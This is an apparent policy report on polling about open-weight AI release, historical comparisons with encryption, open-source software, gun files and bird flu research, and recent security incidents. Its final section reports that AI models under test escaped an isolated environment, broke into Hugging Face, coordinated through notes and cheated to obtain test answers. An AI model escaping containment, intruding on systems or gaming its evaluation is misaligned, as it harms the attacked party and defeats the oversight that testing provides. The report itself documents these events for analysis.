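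Trust in AI companies may well have fallen between 2023 and 2026, but the two questions were structured too differently for anyone to conclude that it fell from 68 per cent to 9. The later answers are still somewhat relevant to open release. Supporters of open weights often argue that closed developers exaggerate the danger to keep out cheaper rivals, and more than two-fifths of Americans suspect AI companies of something similar.

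In the Verasight survey, the same respondents also seemed undecided on one question and decided on another. When asked about a dispute over the safety of a model from the American developer Anthropic, and whether they trusted the company or the government more to judge, 56 per cent said they were not familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion. But when asked whether the federal government should have the authority to block the release of an AI system found to pose a risk, 81 per cent supported it and 19 per cent opposed it. The second question gave respondents no option to say they were unsure. It also assumed that a risk had already been found, though determining whether a system poses a risk is the difficult part of most real decisions.

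### Whether people have a view to report

Respondents can answer a question about open-sourcing without having thought about it before. Most of what they know then comes from the pollster's definition and arguments, which would be different in another pollster's survey.

Verasight found that 90 per cent of American adults had heard of ChatGPT but only 31 per cent had heard of DeepSeek, the best-known Chinese developer of open-weight models. Among those who had heard of at least one AI tool, 3 per cent had used DeepSeek in the previous month. Two-thirds recognised "Meta AI / Llama", but that label combines an assistant with a family of open-weight models, so recognising it is weak evidence that someone knows Llama is available for anyone to download. Similarly, people who have heard of DeepSeek may know it only as an app.

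One poll did use the word "weights". In July 2023 Ipsos asked 1,000 people about voluntary promises that AI companies had made to the White House. According to AI Impacts, 72 per cent supported and 16 per cent opposed companies investing in security to protect model weights, which Ipsos described as "the most important part of an AI system". The question was about theft from companies that want to keep their weights private, so the 72 per cent cannot be counted as opponents of open release. The result is also limited evidence of what people think about weights, because Ipsos told them that weights are important.

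Survey answers also depend on whether a topic comes up alone or in a list. AI Impacts points out that half of respondents to a 2017 survey agreed that AI was humanity's greatest existential threat, while respondents to a 2018 survey ranked it near the bottom of a list of 15 global risks. Asking about open release alone may likewise make it seem more pressing than it would in a list with crime, prices or other AI issues.

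Opinions formed this way may not last. Support for a US government ban on TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app, fell from 50 per cent in March 2023 to 34 per cent two years later, when a third of adults were unsure (Pew Research Center, 2025), even though Americans know TikTok far better than they know any open-weight model.

Pollsters can reduce the problem by telling people more before they ask. In the University of Maryland's "public consultation surveys", respondents read a briefing and then the best arguments for and against a proposal. Experts from each side check the material beforehand. In the summer of 2025 the university surveyed 1,202 adults this way about a proposed treaty against lethal autonomous weapons, and 74 per cent ended up in favour. Such results show what people might think after some study, which can differ from what the public thinks now. On open release, they would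 still be more useful than another yes-or-no question about an unfamiliar term.

How respondents are chosen also matters. The institute recruits from opt-in online panels and weights the answers to match the electorate. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) uses a probability-based panel, selecting people at random before inviting them, and it repeated its main AI questions in the spring and summer of 2026. Adding a question about open release to a survey like this would provide the trend data that is now missing.

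### Unease about speed, and support for testing

In the absence of direct questions about open release, the nearest 2026 evidence concerns the pace of AI development. In an October AP-NORC poll, 64 per cent of Americans said AI is developing too fast (Bull, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Half of voters said the same in another poll a month earlier (Gold, 2026, *The public wants a say in AI development*). CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans want to slow development but not stop it.

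People who say AI development is moving "too fast" might oppose open release because it gives powerful models to more people sooner. But some might favour it because they are worried about a few rich companies racing ahead, and see a freely available model, a few months behind the best, as a check on them. Polls on speed cannot distinguish these two groups.

Questions about testing are closer to the issue of open release. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute polled people on a bill that would require developers of the most powerful systems to run safety tests before releasing them to the public, and 71 per cent supported it while 13 per cent opposed it. A milder proposal, for government experts to test advanced models for national-security risks, had less support, at 59 per cent to 23. When asked whether government review should be required or voluntary, 65 per cent preferred required and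 22 per cent voluntary. Each question included arguments or alternatives, and the answers all leaned towards testing, so the public probably does favour it, even if the exact percentages are unreliable.

A developer canntake back an open-weight model after release, so testing can keep the weights from spreading only if it happens beforehand. Voters who want tests before release should presumably want them at least as much for these models. But the question does not rule out open release. Many of the 71 per cent might be satisfied if a developer ran the tests and published the results before publishing the weights.

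Two details of the same poll are less favourable to open release. The tests in the proposed bill were meant to ensure that bad actors could not weaponise a system. A capable open-weight model would struggle to pass these tests if they were applied literally, because anyone who downloads it can remove its safeguards. The highest figure in the survey was the 86 per cent of voters who agreed that there should be a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful AI systems, which developers cannot provide for weights that people have already downloaded.

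The 86 per cent of American respondents who supported an off switch were agreeing with a short statement that mentioned no downside, and they were probably picturing a machine that refuses to stop. The institute acknowledges that the question specified no mechanism, and it doesn't present the result as opposition to open-weight models at the frontier. Some respondents would surely have changed their answer if told that an off switch would mean nobody could download the most powerful models, though we don't know how many.

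The survey also tested a common argument for open release, that the law should punish people who misuse a model and not its developer. Only 8 per cent chose the option that put all responsibility for illegal activity on users, while 78 per cent preferred mandatory safety measures for developers. Labelling the first option "No regulation" probably lowered its support, but the gap is so wide that a defence of open release based only on punishing users would probably still persuade few people.

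Many people also worry about the misuses that critics mention. In the Verasight survey, 48 per cent of adults were very concerned that AI could help develop biological or chemical weapons, and 51 per cent were very concerned about large cyberattacks on targets such as hospitals and power grids. The questions did not distinguish between open-weight and closed models. If either worry grew, people could want tighter rules for every developer, or only for those who publish weights.

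### Competition with China

Voters' views on China are harder to apply to open release, which can look like either helping a rival or a way of beating one. The June 2026 poll found 64 per cent in favour of limiting the sharing of AI software and hardware with China, Russia and other adversaries, and 16 per cent against. *Bipartisan Majorities Back Three AI Chip Security Bills, New AIPI Poll Finds* (2026) reports on another poll the AI Policy Institute ran a week later, in which two-thirds of voters ranked keeping powerful AI from adversaries above faster innovation.

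If an American company publishes its weights, people in China can download them the same day, so a strict ban on sharing powerful models with China would also rule out publishing them. The January 2025 question included a warning about this effect on open source, and 63 per cent of respondents supported an export ban. Support was 64 per cent in June 2026, when the question did not include the warning. The two questions differ in other ways, but there is no sign that the threat to open-source models deterred many people from supporting a ban.

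None of this covers the situation Congress was debating in late 2026, in which Americans download models from China. An export ban would not stop those downloads. A voter worried about Chinese influence might want to restrict the Chinese models, or might want more open release by American companies to compete with them.

When pollsters ask people to weigh safety against staying ahead, the answers depend heavily on the framing, though caution usually comes out in front:

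- Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports that a majority of 2,702 registered voters preferred stricter regulation in April, even with a warning that the lead might pass to China.
- In March the Napolitan News Service (2026) found that 43 per cent of registered voters saw light regulation as the bigger risk, 33 per cent feared strict rules that could let a country like China take the lead, and 23 per cent were not sure.
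- A Politico poll in September found 63 per cent who saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, notes that respondents were nevertheless split on whether to accept falling behind in order to reduce that risk, and that Trump's voters in particular wanted to keep the lead.

Drawing attention to the rivalry with China can shift opinion. The America's New Majority Project asked people whether they wanted policies that would let Americans develop AI as quickly as possible, then had them consider China becoming the world leader, and asked again. Support rose by 14 points, to 33 per cent. Although this was still a minority, the rise suggests that presenting American open-weight models as the answer to Chinese ones might win over some people who would otherwise want to go slowly. A question about biological weapons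 would presumably make them more cautious.

### Experts, businesses and other countries

There is little survey evidence comparing the views of the public and specialists. MITRE's 2022 *Harris AI Poll* put the same statements to 2,050 members of the American public and a group of technology experts, and found concern and support for government regulation in both groups. The statements covered consumer protection, faked content and investment in safety measures, so the results do not show whether experts and the public differ on publishing weights. Shared support for regulation does not imply agreement on open release, since the researchers and companies who argue most fiercely about open release often agree that AI needs regulation.

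There is more evidence of what businesses do than of what they think. *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (Nolan, 2026) describes companies warming to Chinese models as the gap with closed American models narrows. According to Axios, the shift towards cheaper Chinese alternatives began before Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026. A company that adopts a model has judged that the benefits to the company outweigh the risks to it. It does not have to consider what a stranger might do with the same model, which is what the AI Policy Institute asked voters to think about. Businesses' enthusiasm and voters' opposition can therefore both be sincere, and some people presumably hold both views.

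International polls are mostly about the United States and China, not about how developers release their models. In June 2026 the research firm Public First surveyed 18,000 people in 15 countries. Most now see China as ahead of the United States in AI capability, though China still trails on trust, according to *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* (Constantin, 2026). Americans are less convinced that China is ahead. In a Pew Research Center (2026) survey from the same month, more than a third of them saw China as the leader, according to *More Americans think China is world leader in AI, new survey reveals* (Seth, 2026).

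People outside the United States have practical reasons to see open release differently. For a country with no leading AI company of its own, an open-weight model may be the only strong one it can run without depending on a foreign supplier. The Public First results do not show whether people there would accept a Chinese model in order to have that independence. Someone who distrusts China may still be comfortable with a Chinese model that a local university has altered and runs on its own machines, or may distrust the model wherever it runs. To find out, a pollster would have to describe separately where the model came from and who operates it.

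## How earlier open technologies were judged after things went wrong

Polls on open release are scarce, but the public and governments have already had to judge other things that anyone can copy. Strong encryption, open-source software, files for 3D-printed guns and research on bird flu have all alarmed people, sometimes after an incident and sometimes because of what might happen. Governments tended to pay for fixes to open-source software and to limit what people could publish about guns and germs. But the United States at first restricted encryption and later gave up, and scientific journals published the disputed bird flu papers with their methods included.

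### Strong encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a long secret number, can read it. Governments had the best methods almost to themselves until 1976, when Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a way for people who had never met to exchange secret messages. As businesses and private citizens began using strong encryption, police and spy agencies feared they would no longer be able to eavesdrop on criminals and foreign targets.

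The US government treated encryption software as a munition and required a licence to export it. According to *Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015), written for an advocacy group that favours encryption, officials in 1994 refused most applications to export software with keys longer than 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, few enough for an intelligence agency to try them all, and every extra bit doubles the number. Putting a program on the internet counted as exporting it. The Justice Department investigated the programmer Phil Zimmermann for three years because his free program, PGP, had reached foreign users. Officials let the engineer Phil Karn send a book of encryption code abroad but not a floppy disk holding the same code.

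In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a compromise called the Clipper Chip, which would give telephones strong encryption while the government kept a copy of every key. Of the 320 comments officials received, two were favourable. In a poll of 1,000 Americans reported by Time (1994), two-thirds thought it more important to protect the privacy of phone calls than to preserve police wiretaps, and 80 per cent opposed the chip after the pollsters described it. As in polls on open release, that description may have influenced the answers. The plan collapsed in 1994 after the computer scientist Matt Blaze showed that people could use the chip's encryption and still keep the government out.

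The export limits lasted longer. Kehl and colleagues attribute their end largely to lost sales and foreign competition. A 1998 forecast estimated that the limits would cost the American economy $35 billion to $95 billion over five years. A year later, researchers counted more than 500 foreign companies making or distributing encryption products, which were about as good as the American ones. *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, an academic history, describes the controls as increasingly ineffective by the early 1990s. A majority of the House of Representatives sponsored a bill to relax them, and in 1999 the White House announced that it would lift nearly all the limits on retail products.

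The new rules were especially generous to people who gave their code away. Under the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000), programmers could publish free encryption source code without review as long as they emailed the government the code's web address. Exports to a few countries, such as Iran and North Korea, remained illegal, but posting code publicly online did not count as knowingly sending it there.

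The terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001 tested that decision. McCullagh (2001), in *Clarification and exact wording of encryption poll question*, published the text of a question that *Newsweek* commissioned after the attacks. Of respondents, 54 per cent favoured reducing encryption to help the FBI and CIA monitor suspected terrorists, even if it infringed on privacy and affected business, and 39 per cent did not. The contrast with the Clipper poll suggests that an attack can turn opinion against a technology, though the two polls covered different proposals. Congress did not restore the old export limits. By then, online shops and banks depended on encryption.

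### Apple and the FBI

In December 2015 a married couple killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI recovered an iPhone that one of them had used but could not get past its passcode. A judge ordered Apple to write software to disable a feature that could erase the phone's data after ten wrong guesses. Apple refused, arguing that criminals and governments could use the same software against other customers. Brookings' *A brief history of U.S. encryption policy* suggests that the dispute perhaps led Americans to discuss encryption over dinner for the first time.

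Two polls taken in the same week gave opposite results. The Pew Research Center's *February 18-21, 2016 Omnibus Final Topline* (2016) shows a majority against Apple, while Ipsos' *Apple and the FBI Topline* (2016) shows a plurality in its favour.

| | Pew Research Center | Ipsos |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 1,002 adults, by telephone | 1,284 adults, online |
| Arguments in the question | One from the FBI and one from Apple, in random order | Apple's only |
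| Question | Should Apple unlock the iPhone? | Do you agree with Apple's decision to oppose the court order? |
| Against Apple | 51% | 35% |
| For Apple | 38% | 46% |
| Don't know | 11% | 20% |

iMediaEthics' *Dueling Polls by Pew and Reuters/Ipsos* blames both pollsters. It objects that Pew first asked how much people had heard about an iPhone used in "terrorist attacks", which might have put them on the FBI's side, and that Ipsos gave a long argument for Apple and none for the FBI. The complaint against Ipsos is the stronger one, because Pew at least put both cases. But WGBH (2016) noted that Pew's question was also inaccurate, since the court had asked Apple to disable the erase function and not to unlock the phone itself.

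The Ipsos respondents supported Apple less firmly than the headline result implies. When asked whether the government should be able to look at data on Americans' phones to protect against terrorism, 46 per cent agreed and 42 per cent disagreed. A poll reported by Fortune (2016) in March found the country evenly divided. Politicians on either side could have cited polls from the time as evidence of public support. Later in March the FBI got into the phone with outside help and dropped the case, and Congress never passed a law requiring companies to provide access.

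### Flaws in open-source software

In April 2014 researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, a free program that encrypts connections to websites. Attackers could use the flaw to read fragments of a server's memory, which might contain passwords. According to the Pew Research Center's *Main Findings* (2014), perhaps 500,000 or more websites used the program, and the flaw had gone unnoticed for over two years. Anyone could have read the code in that time, but few people had a financial reason to look for mistakes, because volunteers did most of the work on OpenSSL and few of the companies that relied on it contributed money.

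Pew surveyed 1,501 American adults two weeks or so after the news broke. Sixty per cent had heard of Heartbleed, but only 19 per cent had heard a lot about it, compared with 46 per cent for the tensions between Russia and Ukraine. Among internet users:

- 39 per cent had taken steps such as changing a password or closing an account.
- 29 per cent thought the flaw had put their personal information at risk.
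- 6 per cent thought someone had stolen their information.
- 69 per cent still considered their online accounts and private information generally secure.

More people took precautions than felt at risk, perhaps because changing a password is easy. The Pew Research Center (2014) asked people about their own data and what they did to protect it. None of its questions mentioned open source, so the survey can't show whether anyone blamed the practice of publishing code. It does show that a serious flaw in an open technology can affect much of the internet without causing widespread panic.

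The main response came from industry. Within weeks, Google, Microsoft, Facebook and other large companies agreed to pay for maintaining OpenSSL and similar projects. Governments became more involved after December 2021, when a flaw became public in Log4j, a free tool that records what happens inside other programs. An attacker could take over a computer by getting it to record a particular line of text. The US cybersecurity agency ordered federal departments to install fixes, and the White House invited technology companies and open-source foundations to discuss how to make open-source code safer. In 2022 Germany set up a public fund to pay for maintaining it.

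In the XZ attack, someone using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years winning the trust of the volunteer who ran XZ Utils, a free compression tool, and then added a backdoor, a hidden way into computers that used it. The attacker hid much of the code in files that looked like test data, so someone reading the main program would have missed it. In March 2024 a Microsoft engineer, Andres Freund, noticed that logins on his test machine took about half a second too long and traced the delay to XZ. He found the backdoor before most Linux systems had received it, and users went back to an earlier version.

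The incidents led governments to worry more about how volunteers maintain important software, but not to restrict publishing it. A ban would have made little sense because the people at risk were running the software themselves and wanted it fixed, and a fix was available within days.

### Files for 3D-printed guns

In 2013 a Texas company, Defense Distributed, published files for making a mostly plastic pistol on a 3D printer. The State Department ordered the company to remove them under the same export rules that had once covered encryption. By then people had downloaded the files about 100,000 times, and copies stayed online elsewhere. The company sued, and in 2018 the State Department settled and agreed to let it publish the files from 1 August. YouGov reports that eight states then sued and a judge blocked the release the day before it was due.

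Most voters objected to sharing blueprints for printed guns, although no well-known crime with such a gun had set off the dispute. In The Hill's *Poll*, 79 per cent of voters wanted to make it illegal to provide the blueprints, as did 74 per cent of Republicans. Morning Consult's *Voters Oppose Digitized 3D Gun Blueprints, Support Laws for Self-Made Firearms* (2018) puts opposition to letting individuals post them lower, at 64 per cent. The difference may be partly because The Hill's poll recorded nobody as unsure.

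SurveyMonkey ran a third poll, of 2,096 adults according to Mic's *Americans are mostly united on not wanting blueprints for 3D-printed guns online* (2018), and reported that 81 per cent opposed having the blueprints readily available online. A large majority of gun owners were also opposed, 73 per cent according to SurveyMonkey's page and 76 per cent according to Axios' *Exclusive poll ... Rare consensus across parties* (2018). For comparison, the AI Policy Institute's polls found 47 and 56 per cent against open-sourcing powerful AI models. People know what a gun is for, so they may need less explanation from the pollster to form a view on gun blueprints than on AI models.

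Some people who opposed publication probably did not expect it to raise the crime rate. Rasmussen Reports (2018) found that about half of likely voters expected the instructions to increase violent crime, while 36 per cent expected no effect and 7 per cent expected less crime. These opponents may have thought that nobody should be able to make an untraceable gun at home, however few people would do so. In the Morning Consult poll, 70 per cent wanted the government to regulate self-made guns like all other guns.

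The restrictions on files for 3D-printed guns have lasted. After more lawsuits, responsibility for them passed to the Commerce Department, which had relaxed its controls on encryption code twenty years earlier. In 2020 the department began requiring a licence to post ready-to-print gun files online. New Jersey had already made it a crime to distribute such files to people who are not licensed gun manufacturers. Neither measure could remove the copies people had saved since 2013.

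### The bird flu papers

In 2011 two teams altered H5N1, a bird flu virus, so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as humans do. Wild H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread from person to person. Ron Fouchier's team in the Netherlands sent its paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison sent one to *Nature*. The US government had paid for the work to prepare for a pandemic.

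Fouchier himself did much to alarm people. According to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*, he called his experiment "stupid" and the result "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". In *Science versus Spin*, Sandman (2012) criticises how Fouchier and other scientists communicated about the work. *The New York Times* ran an editorial titled "An Engineered Doomsday". Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024) reports that a foreign government considered one of the drafts too dangerous to post or email.

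The US government asked its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to review the H5N1 papers. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* explains that the board had no legal power to stop or change them. It recommended that the journals publish the findings but leave out details that would help someone repeat the experiments to do harm. *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* calls this request to withhold details unprecedented in scientific research. The board's chair said that people with a legitimate need should still receive the details, much as some AI developers now give vetted testers early access to a model.

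In February 2012, 22 experts convened by the World Health Organization in Geneva recommended publishing the papers in full, according to the blog emptywheel (2012), citing *The New York Times*. The board soon reversed its own recommendation after seeing revised drafts. *Dual-use decision making* gives two arguments for such research, that it raises awareness of a pandemic threat and that it may help scientists develop treatments. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* adds that all the mutations in Fouchier's virus already existed in nature, though not in a single strain. This affects the marginal risk of publication, because an expert could have learned part of the recipe from wild viruses, but the papers showed that the combination worked.

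Both journals published that spring and summer. Controls on the research itself lasted much longer. Flu scientists paused this kind of work for a year. The US government stopped funding some of it in 2014, allowed it again in 2017 under a special review, and imposed a broader halt in 2025. GAO, the audit office of Congress, describes a Senate bill from February 2025 that would cut off federal research grants to institutions that do such experiments.

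There is little sign that public opinion drove any of this in 2012. No major pollster seems to have asked about the papers. Most people still know little about "gain of function" research, the usual name for work that makes a virus more dangerous, despite years of argument over whether such research caused the Covid pandemic. In Rasmussen Reports' *Toplines* (2026), 15 per cent of likely voters said they were very familiar with it, and 55 per cent said they were not very or not at all familiar with it. The alarm of 2011 spread mainly among scientists, journalists and officials, and their concern was enough to cause an international dispute.

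### Why governments reacted differently

| Technology | Who gained most from open access | Could a patch reduce the harm? | Lasting government response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption | Online businesses and their customers | No, criminals could keep using it | Dropped most export limits |
| Open-source software | Almost every company and government | Yes | Ordered fixes and funded maintenance |
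| Gun files | Hobbyists and gun-rights campaigners | No | Required a licence to post files |
| Bird flu papers | Flu researchers, and the public if the work helped prevent a pandemic | No | Allowed publication, then controlled the research |

The ability to patch flaws explains how open-source software was treated, but not how encryption was. No update to PGP could have stopped criminals from using it, yet the US government still lifted restrictions on it. The ability to recall copies explains even less, because nobody could recall copies of any of the four technologies.

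Intended use partly explains the hostility to gun files, since pistols are made for shooting. It also helps explain why officials changed their minds about encryption, which was once used almost entirely by soldiers and spies and later protected credit card numbers. But the bird flu researchers faced hostility even though they were trying to prevent a pandemic.

The less frightening technology ended up under the stricter limits. Papers on an engineered flu that could kill millions came out within months, while the files for a plastic pistol, a much more familiar danger, still need a licence. Dread seems to explain how quickly alarm spreads better than it explains what officials eventually do. It may have mattered more later, when Congress and presidents turned to funding for the flu research.

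The best explanation for these different judgments is who benefited from each technology and how well organised they were. Encryption had the support of the computer industry, and open-source software had that of nearly every large company. The flu researchers were few, but their colleagues sat on the committees that made the decisions. Files for 3D-printed guns had much less support, and even most gun owners opposed them. This also explains why foreign availability mattered much more in the debate over encryption than in the one over guns. Both were easy to find abroad, but only the limits on encryption cost American companies billions in sales.

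Four cases are too few to prove this, and the courts also influenced the outcomes. In 1996 Daniel Bernstein, a student who wanted to publish an encryption program, won a ruling from a federal judge that source code is speech protected by the First Amendment. Defense Distributed made a similar argument about its gun files, but they still became subject to a licensing rule, so a free-speech claim alone does not seem to be enough to prevent regulation.

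### Comparing model weights with software

Supporters of open release often compare weights to open-source software, as the signatories of the July 2026 letter did. Chilson and Whitehair (2024), writing for the Abundance Institute, which promotes new technologies, make this case in detail in *Public Interest Comment on the National Telecommunications and Information Administration*. They cite a review that found open-source code in 96 per cent of 1,607 commercial code bases, and an estimate that such software has created more than $8 trillion in value. They conclude that regulators should start by presuming that the benefits of open weights outweigh the risks, and should punish harmful uses instead of restricting publication.

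The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, rejects the comparison between open software and open-weight models in its *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy*. It argues that openness generally makes software safer because many people review it, whereas anyone can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model and nobody can recall it. It adds that thousands of stripped versions are already on Hugging Face.

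The two sides are partly talking about different kinds of harm. A flaw in software usually hurts the person running it, who therefore wants the patch. OpenSSL's developers, like developers who release model weights, could not recall the old version, but that did little lasting harm because website owners wanted to replace it. Some problems with models are similar. If a hospital's model leaks patient records or gives wrong doses, the hospital has every reason to install a corrected version, and old copies elsewhere hardly matter. But someone who uses a model to write fake invoices has no reason to replace it with a safer one. In cases of misuse, open-weight models resemble gun files more than OpenSSL, because the person who decides whether to update is the one doing the damage.

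Models are also harder to inspect than conventional software. A programmer can find, understand and correct the faulty lines of code behind Heartbleed, but a model's weights contain no such lines, so a developer who wants to change its behaviour has to train it further and test whether that worked. Researchers who have the weights can learn more than those who only see a model's answers. *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, raises the possibility that open access could help them find vulnerabilities, as it does with software.

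Inspection can miss serious flaws in open-source software, though. Heartbleed went unnoticed in public code for two years, and Freund discovered the XZ backdoor because a program ran slowly, not because he was reading its code. People test models in much the same way, by watching for odd behaviour. Experience with open-source software suggests that such checks depend on someone having the time and money to do them, and the same would apply to models.

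Encryption is in some ways a closer match to open model weights than ordinary software is, because critics of encryption and of open weights worry about what users will do rather than about bugs. CSIS asks whether restricting open models would be like restricting exports of nuclear weapons or like the old limits on encryption, which now protects online banking and commerce. The argument from foreign competition also applies to open weights, because American limits on publishing them would leave the Chinese models available, just as American limits on encryption left foreign products on sale.

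But leading AI models are harder to produce than encryption. A few good programmers could write strong encryption from published mathematics, so there was never much hope of keeping it from foreign governments. Few companies can afford to train a leading AI model. If those companies, including the Chinese ones, agreed to delay a release, many people would have to wait for the technology. No such agreement was possible with encryption once hundreds of firms were selling it. The possible harms also differ, because an AI model might help someone design a weapon, while encryption can help hide a plot but not design the weapon.

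The free-speech argument is also weaker than it looks. Chilson and Whitehair rely on the judge's remark in the Bernstein case that music on a player-piano roll is protected even though the roll only gives instructions to a machine. They argue that weights deserve the same protection because they also instruct a machine. But when an appeals court agreed with Bernstein in 1999, it said it was not ruling on all software and stressed that people use source code to exchange ideas. That reasoning doesn't fit weights, which nobody reads to exchange ideas. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the judges could settle the question.

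In the bird flu dispute, the board wanted to remove the dangerous details and publish the rest. A developer can attempt something similar by leaving risky biology out of a model's training data. The Centre for Future Generations recommends research into related methods that erase dangerous knowledge from a finished model, though it admits that a determined user may be able to defeat them. It also points out that the specialised data needed to adapt a model for a dangerous purpose is often harder to get than the model, so governments could protect the data instead. The US government eventually restricted work on dangerous viruses by cutting off research funding, but this would have less effect on AI companies because most of their money comes from investors and customers.

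If organised beneficiaries matter as much as the earlier cases suggest, open-weight models are in a fairly strong position because large technology companies and many business users support them. But a general-purpose model can have the uses of several of these earlier technologies. The same model might protect a bank's data, find flaws in its software and help a stranger make a virus, so people can reasonably compare it to different technologies depending on which use they have in mind.

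The Centre for Future Generations warns that one serious misuse could discredit open weights altogether, as accidents did for nuclear power. The Heartbleed, Log4j and XZ security failures did not discredit open-source software, and encryption remained in public use after the attacks of 2001. These precedents are encouraging for supporters of open release but limited, because none of the software failures caused mass deaths and investigators did not establish that encryption had made the 2001 attacks possible.

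## How security incidents change the perceived danger

How alarming an incident seems depends partly on what people learn about it and in what order. First, someone discloses the incident, and then investigators work out who or what caused it, a step called attribution. Companies, politicians and campaigners interpret the event, often to support what they already wanted. They often start before anyone knows the cause, so a mistaken first impression can spread widely. After a few months, most people remember a rough version at best.

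Four security incidents between 2023 and 2026 have affected the reputation of open-weight models or their developers, although no one has shown that a criminal used an open-weight model to attack anybody in any of them.

### The LLaMA leak

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, in February 2023 and gave the weights only to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan, and copies spread quickly. Nobody has publicly identified the person. Anyone with a copy could pass it on, which was an obvious weakness in Meta's plan.

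Programmers who wanted open models welcomed the leak. Within weeks they had smaller versions running on laptops, and in May a Google engineer argued in a leaked memo that outsiders' work on such models was catching up with Google's and OpenAI's. In June two US senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. They complained that the company had released the model with too little restraint, and warned of fraud, malware and harassment.

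The senators mostly described harm that might happen later. Investigators have not publicly tied any major crime to the leaked files. The leak also did not stop Meta from publishing the weights of its next version, Llama 2, in July 2023 for almost anyone to download. People now often describe the first LLaMA as an open model, although Meta had tried to control who got it.

### The exposed DeepSeek database

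On 29 January 2025 the security company Wiz disclosed that DeepSeek had left a database open on the internet without a password. It held more than a million log entries, including users' chats and secret keys for the company's systems. Wiz had warned DeepSeek before the disclosure, and DeepSeek quickly closed the database. The database was easy to trace to DeepSeek because it was at one of the company's own web addresses. It is unclear whether anyone else had copied the data.

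DeepSeek was already famous when the news broke. Earlier that week, its app had topped Apple's US download chart, and Nvidia had lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day as investors reacted to DeepSeek's R1 model.

The exposed chats came from people using DeepSeek's own service, so the exposure had nothing to do with open release. Closed developers make similar mistakes. In March 2023, a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. If anything, the DeepSeek exposure was a reason to download the model instead of using the app. But a reader who knew DeepSeek only as the Chinese company with the free model could easily have become more wary of both the app and the model. Several governments soon banned the app, mostly because of wider worries about data going to China.

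### The breach at Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face made a much more serious incident public in its *Security incident disclosure*. Earlier that week, the company had found an intruder in part of its internal systems. The intruder was an autonomous AI agent, a program that uses a language model to choose and carry out its own steps. It had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face found no sign that the agent had altered the public models on its site, and reported the breach to law enforcement.

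Staff had to analyze more than 17,000 logged actions to understand what the agent had done. They first sent the logs to leading hosted models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands and the safeguards could not distinguish investigating an attack from planning one. The staff then ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, on their own machines. The analysis took hours, when it would usually have taken days, and the stolen credentials in the logs never left the company's systems.

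Hugging Face did not yet know which model had driven the attack. It said the model might have been a hosted one with bypassed safeguards or an open-weight one without restrictions.

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that a combination of its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, had broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI had been testing how well the models could exploit software flaws, and had made them less likely to refuse such work so that the test would show their full ability. The models were supposed to stay inside an isolated environment, but they got onto the internet and broke in to look for the test's answers.

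OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a fuller account from 26 August, attributes most of the intrusion to the unreleased model, which the company had built only for research. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents that were stuck left notes for one another, which OpenAI had not intended to be possible, and 93 per cent of the tasks they discussed were among those 198. Most of the agents had already got the right answer by cheating, but they carried on because they had read that the test also checked the method behind an answer. OpenAI's version did not, so the break-in did not raise their scores.

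OpenAI was slow to realise that the attack on Hugging Face was its own. One of its teams had noticed agents with unauthorised internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in July did not understand how far the behaviour had gone. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), when Hugging Face disclosed the breach, OpenAI asked whether it had been a victim. Four days later, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials that its own investigation had found. Hugging Face had already cancelled them, and OpenAI realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident.

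| Date in 2026 | Event | What the public knew about the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 9–13 July | OpenAI's models attack Hugging Face | Nothing |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the breach | An AI agent, model unknown |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its models to the breach | No change |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role | OpenAI models under test |
| 27–28 July | Hugging Face publishes a technical timeline, and OpenAI adds details | The unreleased model was an internal prototype |
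| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its full report | The prototype did most of the damage |

Smaller details also changed. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports a final count of 17,600 actions, most of which failed, and identifies Anthropic's Opus and Fable as the models that had refused to help. According to the first reports, the agents had gotten into the systems of Modal Labs, a cloud company. Hugging Face then clarified that the agents had used a customer's unsecured program on Modal and that Modal's own infrastructure was intact.

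### Before and after the attribution

For five days, people could reasonably suspect an open-weight model. One commenter under Hugging Face's post wondered how the attackers were "doing this with open weights". Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach*, published the day before OpenAI's announcement, named no culprit but noted that the Trump administration was weighing a ban on open-source models. The disclosure also came out the day Moonshot launched Kimi K3, as The Stack pointed out, so many readers would have read about it amid alarm about Chinese models. No pollster seems to have asked people that week what kind of model they blamed, so it's unclear how many shared the commenter's suspicion.

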